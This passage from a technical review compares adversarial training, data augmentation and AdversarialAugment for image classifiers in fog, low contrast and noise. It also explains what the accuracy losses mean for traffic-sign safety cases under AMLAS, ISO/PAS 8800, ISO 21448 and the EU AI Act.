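Training data may affect a model's reliance on backgrounds more than adversarial training does. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites research that ranked ImageNet images by their spurious clues and found that reliance on those clues depends more on the training data than on the training method. That fits the success of Mixed-Rand training in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where the network learned from the data that backgrounds don't reliably indicate what the object is. A developer who expects objects to appear in unfamiliar places can collect or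 compose images that show them there, but would still need to check that the network hasn't lost accuracy in familiar places.

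## Do newer architectures, more data or combined training remove the losses?

Most of the evidence on fog and low contrast comes from convolutional networks trained with pixel perturbations and little else. Researchers have since tried transformers, pre-training, stronger data augmentation and attacks that imitate natural changes to an image. Of these, augmentation improves accuracy on fog and low contrast the most, but it works without adversarial training. No network tested on both fog and small-norm attacks did well on both.

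### Transformers and extra training images

Gavrikov and colleagues included a small transformer, XCiT-S12, in their comparison of networks with people. It scored 98.9% on low-contrast images after standard training and 47.6% after ℓ∞ adversarial training, a fall of 51 points, compared with 54 for the ResNet-50. The adversarially trained transformer still scored higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (29.3%), mostly because it started 15 points higher. These results cover only one transformer and one test, which did not include fog.

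Extra training images improve average accuracy on small corrupted images. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) report that the strongest network they knew of with ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training misclassified 12.3% of CIFAR-10-C images. It was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and extra data. Their own ResNet-50, trained with the same budget but no extra data, misclassified 17.4%. The two networks may differ in more than their data, and because 12.3% is an average, accuracy in fog could still have fallen. Their ResNet-50 also reached 12.3% when trained with AugMix, a data augmentation method, instead of adversarial training.

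These results do not show what happens with web-scale pre-training, generated training images or adversarially fine-tuned encoders from image-text models. More data could raise clean accuracy and so shrink the part of the losses caused by lower clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the losses on fog and contrast are much larger than the loss on clean images, and there is no obvious reason why extra data should remove the difference.

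### Sparse fine-tuning of a pre-trained transformer

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training a pre-trained network on adversarial images. Keeping most of the original weights fixed might preserve more of the original accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested a version of this idea on ViT-B, a transformer with about 85 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet.

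They first measured which weights accumulate the largest gradients during adversarial training, using CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The top 5% of weights received 67.7% of the total. Setting those weights to zero in an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter for more than robustness.

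Their method runs adversarial training for one epoch to find the high-gradient weights in the transformer's main layers, then trains only those weights, 3.6% of the network, for 40 epochs. They compared it with adversarial training of all the weights and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The corruption figures below are averages over the 15 corruptions and five severities.

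| Test | Before adversarial training | All weights | LoRA | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 86.8% | 76.2% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.5% | 52.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 51.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | not reported | 72.8% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | not reported | 60.1% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
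| CIFAR-10 under PGD attack | 0.0% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 44.4% |

Every form of adversarial training lowered average accuracy on corrupted images, by more than 10 points on CIFAR-10-C and more than 20 on Tiny-ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarially training all the weights lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on corrupted images and 11.2 on clean ones, so lower clean accuracy could explain the whole average loss. The perturbation budget was 8/255, which Kireev and colleagues had found too large for corruptions on a smaller network, so a smaller budget might have done better.

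Sparse training, which freezes most of the weights, also gave lower clean accuracy than full training on all three datasets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off remains. Sparse training did improve adversarial accuracy on shifted images. Under PGD attack, the sparse network scored 28.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and the fully trained network scored 25.1%. On the most severe corruptions, they scored 27.9% and 25.2%.

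The study does not break down results by corruption, so we cannot tell whether performance on fog and contrast recovered. It also gives no standardly trained baseline for CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, so we can compare the adversarially trained networks only with each other on those datasets.

### Adding adversarial training to data augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images while keeping their labels correct. AutoAugment learns from data which alterations to apply and is designed to raise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues reported that it gave the best robustness then known on CIFAR-10-C, without adversarial training. Calian and colleagues are less positive about learned augmentation policies, citing Taori and colleagues' finding that such policies do poorly on blur and speckle noise. These results are for AutoAugment as an alternative to adversarial training, so they do not show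 how the two work together.

Kireev and colleagues added their perceptual adversarial training, RLAT, to AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized ImageNet and ANT. AugMix applies several short random chains of simple image operations and blends the results. An optional consistency term penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. DeepAugment passes images through an image-to-image network with randomly altered weights. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings, and ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to generate.

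| Dataset and augmentation | Clean accuracy, alone → with RLAT | Corruption accuracy, alone → with RLAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 95.0% → 94.8% | 86.6% → 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix with consistency term | 95.0% → 94.8% | 88.6% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepAugment | 94.1% → 93.6% | 85.3% → 87.8% |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix | 86.7% → 86.8% | 52.3% → 54.8% |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix with consistency term | 88.4% → 87.1% | 59.3% → 61.1% |
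| ImageNet-100, Stylized ImageNet | 86.6% → 86.5% | 53.7% → 54.3% |
| ImageNet-100, ANT | 85.9% → 85.3% | 57.7% → 58.3% |

RLAT raised average corruption accuracy in every row, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Clean accuracy barely changed in most rows but fell by 1.3 points in the best ImageNet-100 combination. Most of the improvement in corruption accuracy came from augmentation. On ImageNet-100, AugMix with the consistency term gained almost 12 points over standard training, while RLAT alone gained 1.3.

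Ordinary adversarial training helps less. On CIFAR-10, adding either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training to AugMix with the consistency term gave 89.0%, only 0.4 points more than the augmentation alone.

None of these combinations has results broken down by corruption. RLAT without augmentation did much worse than standard training on fog and contrast corruptions. Adding RLAT to AugMix might bring back some of that loss, even though it raises the overall score.

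AugMix's gain on CIFAR-10-C may also come partly from similarities between its operations and the benchmark's corruptions. Rusak and colleagues noticed that one operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look JPEG-compressed. Any gain from such similarities might not carry over to conditions the operations do not resemble.

Adding RLAT to other training methods did not consistently improve scores on new kinds of images. On the ImageNet-100 categories of ImageNet-R, AugMix alone scored 31.5%, and adding RLAT raised this to 33.2%, the same as the standard network. RLAT raised the Stylized ImageNet network's score from 35.1% to 37.0% but lowered ANT's from 33.3% to 32.8%.

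### AdvProp's separate normalisation statistics

AdvProp takes another approach to combining clean and adversarial images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a stable scale. For a signal $z$, the layer computes

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for later use, when the network may see one image at a time. Adversarial images can produce different means and standard deviations from clean ones. If both kinds share a layer, the stored averages may suit neither.

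AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers and works as follows.

1. Make an adversarial copy of each image in the batch.
2. Pass the clean images through the network using the main normalisation layers.
3. Pass the adversarial copies through the same network using the second set of normalisation layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights. The two passes share all the weights outside the normalisation layers.
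5. After training, discard the second set and use only the main layers.

The deployed network has thus learned from adversarial images but normalises every input as if it were clean. Kireev and colleagues tested it with ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10-C. The noise row averages the three noise corruptions, and the mCE row is calculated from their published accuracies, with the standard network as the baseline.

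| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | AdvProp | ℓ2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.8% | 92.0% |
| Noise | 52.9% | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Average of the 15 | 74.6% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| mCE | 100 | 74 | 80 |

AdvProp recovers almost all the accuracy lost in fog and most of that lost on clean images, but only about 40% of the loss on contrast. It also gives up almost 5 points on noise. ℓ2 training has slightly higher average accuracy, but AdvProp has a better mCE because its error rate in fog is barely higher than the standard network's.

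The separate layers may not explain all of the improvement, since the comparison also changes the norm. Kireev and colleagues published no per-corruption results for ordinary ℓ∞ training, and on average AdvProp beat it by only 0.2 points. They found that AdvProp can take up to 50% more training time. They did not report its accuracy under attack, so a developer who needs protection against attacks would have to measure it.

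### Replacing pixel changes with realistic corruptions

Perceptual adversarial training limits the attacker by a measure of visual similarity instead of the size of pixel changes. It did better than ordinary ℓ∞ training on contrast but not in fog, and both methods scored well below standard training. In figures that its developers supplied to Calian and colleagues, a perceptually trained network scored 66.5% in fog and 61.2% on contrast, compared with 67.1% and 52.1% for ℓ∞ training and 89.5% and 84.0% for standard training.

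Calian and colleagues let the attacker alter a second neural network instead. Their method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), uses image-to-image networks that normally return something close to the image they receive, such as a compression network or EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution images. Small changes to such a network's weights produce colour shifts, blurring and other plausible damage. For each training image, AdA looks for the weight changes that most increase the classifier's loss:

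$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi} \le \nu} L\left(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\right), \qquad \|\delta\|_{2,\phi} = \max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $c_\phi$ is the image-to-image network with weights $\phi$, and $\delta_i$ is the change to the weights $\phi_i$ of layer $i$. With the limit $\nu$ at 0.015, the norm of $\delta_i$ can be at most 1.5% of the norm of $\phi_i$. The search works like PGD, but it adjusts the image-to-image network's weights instead of the pixels. It starts from a small random change to those weights and runs for ten steps on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet. If the resulting image differs from the original by more than a set limit, AdA blends the two until it is within the limit.

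The classifier then trains on the resulting image with the original label. AdA's images are often far outside any usual pixel budget, but the classifier never trains on perturbations added directly to the pixels.

### What AdA recovers and what it gives up

Calian and colleagues trained every network in the next table with the same 50-layer design. The last column gives accuracy under a strong ℓ2 attack of size 0.5.

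| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | Average of the 15 corruptions | Fog | Contrast | Under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2% | 70.6% | 83.0% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, budget 8/255 | 86.1% | 76.4% | 59.9% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, budget 0.5 | 91.0% | 82.6% | 66.1% | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| AdA (EDSR) | 93.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 85.1% | 9.3% |
| AugMix | 96.1% | 87.7% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
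| AugMix and AdA (EDSR) | 96.2% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 6.9% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 2.9% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA (EDSR) | 94.9% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 93.8% | 18.6% |

AdA alone beats standard training on clean images, in fog and at low contrast. But the standard network is a weak baseline. Its clean accuracy of 91.2% is about 4 points below that of Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18, and a stronger baseline would have shrunk every gain in the table.

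Searching for harmful changes improved accuracy in fog and on contrast in experiments by Calian and colleagues. With only the random starting changes to the weights, accuracy was 83.7% in fog and 71.8% on contrast. With the full ten rounds of search, it was 88.2% and 85.1%. This suggests that the problem with ordinary adversarial training is the kind of change it allows, rather than the worst-case search itself.

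Results depend heavily on the choice of image-to-image network. A compression network imitated the benchmark's fog better than EDSR did, but training with it gave only 59.1% accuracy in fog. It also cut clean accuracy to 75.2%, probably because the network blurs such small images. Training with a method that can imitate fog does not necessarily make a classifier more accurate in fog. Similarly, training on noise with fog's spectrum made Yin and colleagues' network worse in fog.

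Adding AdA to AugMix and DeepAugment set a record for average error on CIFAR-10-C in 2021, but the gain was only 0.2 points, and accuracy in fog fell by 1.5 points. Almost all the benefit came from pixelation, where error fell from 12.3% to 7.7%. Average error on the other 14 corruptions rose slightly. AugMix had already raised accuracy on fog and contrast above 92%, which left AdA little room to improve there.

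On ImageNet, Calian and colleagues used four image-to-image networks at once, and the average improved more. The mCE baseline here is AlexNet.

| ImageNet training | Clean | mCE | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 82.4 | 53.9% | 36.7% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 71.6% | 70.1 | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 69.3% | 62.9 | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The combination with AdA has the best mCE but the lowest clean accuracy of the three, 5.6 points below standard training. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2, the re-collected photographs, is lower by a similar amount, at 57.6% against 63.0%. Adding AdA raised accuracy on the contrast corruption and lowered it by 3.5 points in fog, where it still stayed above the standard network's.

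AdA protects much less against small-norm attacks than training on those attacks does. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with AdA alone resists 9% of ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with 67% for one trained against them. On ImageNet, the best combination scored 3.9% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255, which is a quarter of the usual test limit. Calian and colleagues expected this because AdA does not train on pixel perturbations.

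The two goals conflict throughout their CIFAR-10 results. Of the 31 networks they tested, six kept more than half their accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, and all six used ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training or its variants. None of the six scored above 66.1% in fog or 55.2% on contrast. The next most resistant network, which combined AdA with DeepAugment, scored 86.8% in fog and 88.6% on contrast, but only 26.3% under attack.

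These results do not prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Calian and colleagues never combined ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training with AugMix. Kireev and colleagues did, but published only averages. Training a network with both methods, using a perturbation budget of 0.5 or more, and testing it separately in fog, at low contrast and under attack would help show whether the conflict can be avoided.

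### Learning what bad weather looks like

AdA does not aim at any particular condition. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes training with models of natural variation, which do. Such a model $G$ takes an image and a setting $\delta$ and returns the same scene under changed conditions, for example with more snow. Training then uses the familiar objective with $G$ in place of the added perturbation:

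$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, G(x,\delta), y)\right]$$

The attacker now chooses the worst weather setting in the allowed set $\Delta$ instead of the worst pixel changes. Robey tested this approach on CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images taken under difficult conditions, so its test is the closest among these remedies to the task of a vehicle camera that reads signs.

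The protection can only be as good as $G$. A developer who learns $G$ from images of light snow has no reason to expect better accuracy in dense fog, and the objective does not protect against small pixel changes. But the developer can compare the images that $G$ produces with photographs of the conditions the classifier will meet. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget cannot be checked this way, because it does not correspond to any amount of fog.

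## What do the losses do to a safety claim about an operational design domain?

A company that adversarially trains its traffic-sign classifier has to revisit the safety claim it wrote for the old network. Much of the test evidence no longer applies, and an average score can hide that the new network does worse in fog. Engineers may also mistake high adversarial accuracy for evidence that the network tolerates bad weather, because they call both kinds of tolerance "robustness".

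### An assurance argument for the sign classifier

So far the classifier's ODD covers daylight and light fog on one country's roads. Suppose the company extends it to overcast skies, when signs stand out less from their surroundings, and to dusk, when the camera's images are noisier. The top claim is still that the classifier misreads speed-limit signs too rarely to create an unreasonable risk, and the company might divide it like this.

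| Part of the claim | What it asserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | Misreadings stay below an agreed limit | Tests on daytime road images |
| Light fog | The limit holds down to a stated visibility in metres | Tests on road images with known visibility |
| Overcast sky | The limit holds at the lowest contrast the ODD allows | Tests on low-contrast road images |
| Dusk | The limit holds at the camera's highest expected noise level | Tests on images with that noise |
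| Leaving the ODD | The vehicle notices and stops safely | Tests of the monitor and the stopping manoeuvre |
| Tampering | Nobody can easily cause a dangerous misreading | Attacks on the classifier and on printed signs |

The top claim needs every row. A good result in one row can't make up for a bad one in another.

Hawkins (2025) derives an agreed limit for stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He follows *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization usually called ISO/PAS 8800. The derivation goes roughly as follows.

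1. A safety analysis sets how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Dividing by the number of stop signs it will meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's architect decides how many frames must contain a detection. The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early those detections must come.
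4. The classifier's requirement is then to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and to place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Another requirement limits false detections, since a needless stop invites a rear-end collision.
5. Developers can't train directly on metres and miles, so they turn these requirements into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit.
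6. A separate robustness requirement demands the same score over ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs. Fog has four levels, from none to high.

The numbers come from a worked example, but the order of the steps matters. Adversarial training doesn't affect the first four steps, because the acceptable number of missed signs doesn't depend on the network, but it does affect whether the network meets the last two.

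Classification accuracy is also a crude proxy for the risk in the top claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which gives a step-by-step method for building safety arguments, notes that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. Two networks with equal accuracy in fog could therefore differ a lot in risk.

### Evidence from before retraining

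In AMLAS, the claim that a model meets its safety requirements refers to one particular model and the data that produced it. Adversarial training produces a different model, so fog tests of the old network don't cover the software now in the vehicle. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with and without adversarial training differed by 17 points in fog.

The company can keep its description of the ODD, its limits on misreading and its checks on the labels of the test images, because these don't depend on the network's weights. It has to replace the test results for every row of the table, including the rows where it expects an improvement.

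Some of the lapsed evidence is easy to overlook. AMLAS recommends monitoring the system while it runs, for instance by comparing its inputs with the training data, and mentions that the model's own confidence can sometimes help. A company that set an alarm threshold using the old network's confidence scores can't assume that the threshold still works. In earlier tests, adversarial training changed a network's calibration, and ℓ∞ training made it harder to use the network's confidence to recognise unfamiliar images. The row about leaving the ODD may therefore fail even if the company has not changed the monitor.

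Safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle can lose their justification too. Under AMLAS, developers predict and log the errors the model will make, then design the surrounding system to stay acceptably safe despite them. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector has a required accuracy of 80%, and the system takes the majority answer over several consecutive frames. This works well for intermittent errors.

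Fog tends to last from one frame to the next, so errors in neighboring frames can be related. Suppose a network misreads 27% of foggy frames, as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did on average. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about 13% of the time. If the network misread each sign in either all five frames or none, the vote would be wrong 27% of the time, no better than a single frame. The real rate lies somewhere in between. The company has to measure how errors cluster in the new network, because adversarially trained networks tend to give steadier answers across video frames, which can include repeating the same mistake.

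Retraining only a small part of the network doesn't avoid the problem, since the transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang sparsely fine-tuned also lost clean accuracy.

### Averages that hide a lost condition

A company could write its weather requirement as a minimum average corruption accuracy of, say, 80%. On the CIFAR-10-C figures from Yin and colleagues, the standard network would fail with 77.3% and the adversarially trained one would pass with 81.0%, even though it makes almost three times as many errors in fog.

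No road presents all 15 corruptions equally often, so a better summary weights each condition by how often the vehicle meets it. If $w_c$ is the share of images taken in condition $c$ and $e_c$ is the network's error rate there, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

The example below uses invented shares and accuracies from Yin and colleagues, with shot noise representing noisy images. It is only an illustration, because CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles rather than signs, the corruptions are synthetic, and each error rate is an average over severities that may not match any real mixture of light and heavy fog.

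| Condition | Share of images | Error, standard | Error, adversarial | Contribution, standard | Contribution, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 3.7% | 12.8% | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Fog | 10% | 10.0% | 27.4% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Low contrast | 5% | 17.8% | 23.0% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 5% | 32.3% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| **Overall** | 100% | | | **6.5%** | **15.0%** |

The overall error more than doubles, rising by 8.5 points. Clear images add 7.2 points, fog adds 1.7 and low contrast adds 0.3, while lower error on noisy images offsets less than one point. The drop in accuracy on clear images adds much more error than the fog loss because most driving in this mixture happens in clear conditions, although the fog loss is the more striking result in the benchmark.

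Adversarial training wins if noise is common enough. With only clear and noisy images, it costs 9.01 points on the clear ones and gains 15.02 on the noisy ones, so the share of noisy images $n$ must satisfy

$$15.02\,n > 9.01\,(1-n), \qquad n > \frac{9.01}{24.03} \approx 0.375$$

The retrained network would make fewer errors than the original only if more than 37% of the images were noisy. The threshold is 38% for impulse noise and 44% for speckle noise. With shot noise, it rises to 41% if another 10% of the images are foggy.

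An average weighted by exposure can also hide a loss in one condition, and gains in other conditions do not help a driver in that one. Kireev and colleagues' network with a tuned ℓ2 budget of 0.1, for example, gained a lot on noise and lost little on clean images. On a mixture of 80% clear, 15% noisy and 5% foggy images, their published accuracies imply that overall error falls from 11.6% to 9.0%, while error in fog almost doubles, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

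The robustness requirement Hawkins uses is safer because his verification finds the level of haze (his stand-in for fog) at which the network's score drops below 0.90. The selected network met the requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. But combining several requirements into one mAP score is also a kind of averaging, and Hawkins warns that developers need to understand how each measure contributes to it.

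Under a limit of this kind, adversarial training can also shrink an ODD. Suppose the company required 80% accuracy in fog and used Ford and colleagues' results by severity. The standard network would meet the requirement up to severity 4, but the adversarially trained one only up to severity 2, since it scored 79.2% at severity 3. The company would have to lower the fog limit in its ODD, and the vehicle's monitor would have to recognise thinner fog in time to stop. Hawkins mentions this outcome, in which the requirement is renegotiated so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

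### "Robust" to attack and "robust" to weather

"Robust" refers to small worst-case changes in pixel values in the test report, but to ordinary weather in the ODD. Tests showing that a network is robust therefore don't establish that it meets an ODD requirement for robustness in fog, though the shared word makes that conclusion seem plausible.

The safety guidance AMLAS anticipates this problem. It defines robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, and gives flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. It also discusses mathematical proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, and notes that such a proof "does little to inform the user" about rain. On the 0-to-255 scale, 0.06 is about 15 levels, nearly twice the usual ℓ∞ test limit for CIFAR-10. Even a proof covering changes that large would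 not support the fog row of the table, and measured adversarial accuracy is weaker evidence than a proof.

The guidance lists proofs of local robustness as a possible kind of verification evidence, provided that someone translates ε into a quantity that is meaningful for the system, such as a steering angle. Nobody has a way to translate ε into metres of visibility for a camera in fog.

It is also a mistake to assume that a network that handles corrupted images well will resist attack. Kireev and colleagues showed with PLAT that such a network may have no resistance.

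A company can avoid confusing claims about weather with claims about attacks by stating what varies, by how much, and what accuracy remains, rather than just calling a classifier "robust". For example, it could claim that the classifier reads at least 99% of speed-limit signs correctly when visibility is 200 metres or more, and separately that it keeps half its accuracy when an attacker shifts each pixel value by up to eight levels.

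### What the standards require

Several standards and one law are relevant to the sign classifier or to similar systems. The table summarises how each treats the difference between weather and attacks, and what that means for a retrained model.

| Document | Natural variation and attack | Fresh evidence after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Describes operating conditions, with no attacker among them | Outside its subject |
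| ISO 21448 | Covers natural conditions and excludes cybersecurity threats | Changes to the system lead back to its specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covers errors of AI elements; its scope doesn't mention attacks | Has a clause on retraining, revalidation and reapproval |
| UL 4600 | Includes misleading sensor data and physical attacks | Scope statement leaves this open |
| AMLAS | Defines robustness by natural variation; treats attacks separately | Repeats the deployment stage for every update |
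| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Puts them in separate paragraphs | Requires consistent performance, without a specific retest |

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how developers should describe an operational design domain (ODD). Its environmental headings are temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates (where fog would naturally fit), illumination and connectivity. They omit low contrast and image noise because these are properties of images. A developer therefore has to work out which weather and lighting produce these effects before applying a benchmark result on contrast to the ODD.

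ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD, which specifies what the system can do, from the target operational domain, the real environment where people will use it. If that environment includes conditions outside the ODD, the developer needs extra measures to reduce the risk. Lowering the ODD's fog limit after adversarial training widens this gap, because the fog on the road stays the same. The standard requires an ODD definition to be testable and recommends testing both inside and outside the ODD, but doesn't cover test procedures.

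ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with hazards in vehicles whose parts all work as designed. It analyses them in terms of functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the design, and triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. The adversarially trained classifier's low sensitivity to faint differences between pixels would be a functional insufficiency, and fog would be its triggering condition. The developer then has to judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, one remedy is a functional restriction, such as a lower fog limit.

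The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so evidence of adversarial accuracy belongs in a different file. These exclusions will probably remain, since ISO has approved a project with the same ones, apparently for the next edition. The standard's clause on modifications ends with an update of the specification and design. On a natural reading, retraining a model adversarially is such a modification, and the search for triggering conditions would have to start again.

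ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in vehicles, comes closest to addressing the fog problem directly. ISO describes its scope as unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. According to the requirements as Hawkins reproduces them, developers must identify and report cases in which the AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its input space, and document known insufficiencies together with the parts of the input space where they occur. An adversarially trained classifier that passes in daylight and fails in fog is such a case, and an average score alone would not satisfy these requirements.

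ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and another on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. According to its introduction, the field is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on products or processes. The document focuses on principles for an argument that each project builds for itself, so the company still has to decide how much accuracy in fog is enough.

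A related ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety (2024) covers adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs in their own clause, another sign that safety engineers regard attacks as a separate subject.

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Its third edition also covers autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Unlike ISO 21448, it covers natural and hostile causes in one document. According to GlobalSpec, its scope includes misleading sensor data and the effects of biased training data. Underwriters Laboratories also lists foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. This makes UL 4600 more complete, but it also leaves more room for confusion over "robust", because evidence about both kinds of cause goes into the same safety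 case. Its publisher calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

AMLAS always requires both performance and robustness requirements, and at least one verification activity for each requirement. It includes security requirements only if they affect how safety-critical the model's output is. Developers must log erroneous inputs and allow for them when they integrate the model, and AMLAS mentions adversarial behaviour as one source of these inputs. Whenever developers update the model, they must also repeat the deployment stage, including integration tests against operational scenarios. AMLAS doesn't say that they must repeat the earlier verification stage, but its claims name the specific model, so the claims about an updated model would be unsupported without new verification results.

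The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which includes fog. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples. Adversarial accuracy is therefore evidence for paragraph 5, not for "robustness" under paragraph 4.

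Article 15's wording differs from that of machine-learning researchers, who often divide robustness itself into adversarial and non-adversarial (or natural) robustness. Nolte and colleagues discuss this mismatch in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They find shortcomings in the provisions and want their analysis to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will put Article 15 into practice.

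Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If retraining lowers the system's accuracy, the declared level goes out of date. Article 15 has no retest rule, but Article 43 of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 15 would also not directly bind the maker of an approved road vehicle, because Article 2 of the Act exempts products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of these duties. The Commission still has to take those duties into account when it writes later vehicle rules. A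 similar classifier in a roadside system that controls traffic could fall under Article 15 directly.

### When adversarial training strengthens the case

The exposure example puts adversarial training at a disadvantage because it uses a network trained with a budget of 8/255. With Kireev and colleagues' tuned budget, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on clean images and rises by 28.7 points on noisy ones. If the remaining images are clear, the retrained network is more accurate overall once noisy images make up about 5% of the total. A camera that works mostly at dusk or in tunnels could easily exceed that share, and adversarial training would give the dusk row of the argument much better evidence than standard training.

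The advantage disappears again once the mixture includes fog. With the original shares of 80% clear, 10% fog, 5% low contrast and 5% noise, the tuned network has an overall error of 10.1%, compared with 8.6% for the standard network. There is therefore a good case for adversarial training in an ODD that excludes fog and low contrast and has plenty of sensor noise, which might describe a warehouse or a tunnel better than a road.

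Even on shot noise, the network that Yin and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise did better than the adversarially trained one, scoring 92.3% against 82.8%. It also did better on clean images, at 93.7% against 87.3%. The shot noise comparison favors it because shot noise resembles the noise it trained on, but a company worried about sensor noise can presumably train on something that resembles its own sensor's noise. For weather in general, AutoAugment does better still. On the shares in the table above, its overall error would be 4.3%, lower than the standard network's 6.5%.

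The best reason to keep adversarial training is that none of these alternatives deals with attackers. A company that gives it up has a gap in the tampering row, since Calian and colleagues' standard network lost all its accuracy under attack. Underwriters Laboratories, commenting on an American framework for managing AI risk, said that small physical changes to known objects can produce harmful behaviour. It cited *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, in which researchers fooled classifiers with altered road signs. A safety case that ignores this possibility is incomplete, even if the classifier classifies signs accurately in fog.

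The frequency of attacks matters less than the frequency of fog, because an attacker chooses the time and place. Even so, if the standard network failed on every attacked image and the adversarially trained one failed on half of them, the error rates in the exposure table imply that roughly one image in seven would have to be under attack before adversarial training lowered the overall error. Nobody expects that many attacks on public roads. The argument for defending the classifier therefore depends on the consequences of a single successful attack, such as a vehicle driving past a stop sign at speed, rather than on the error rate.

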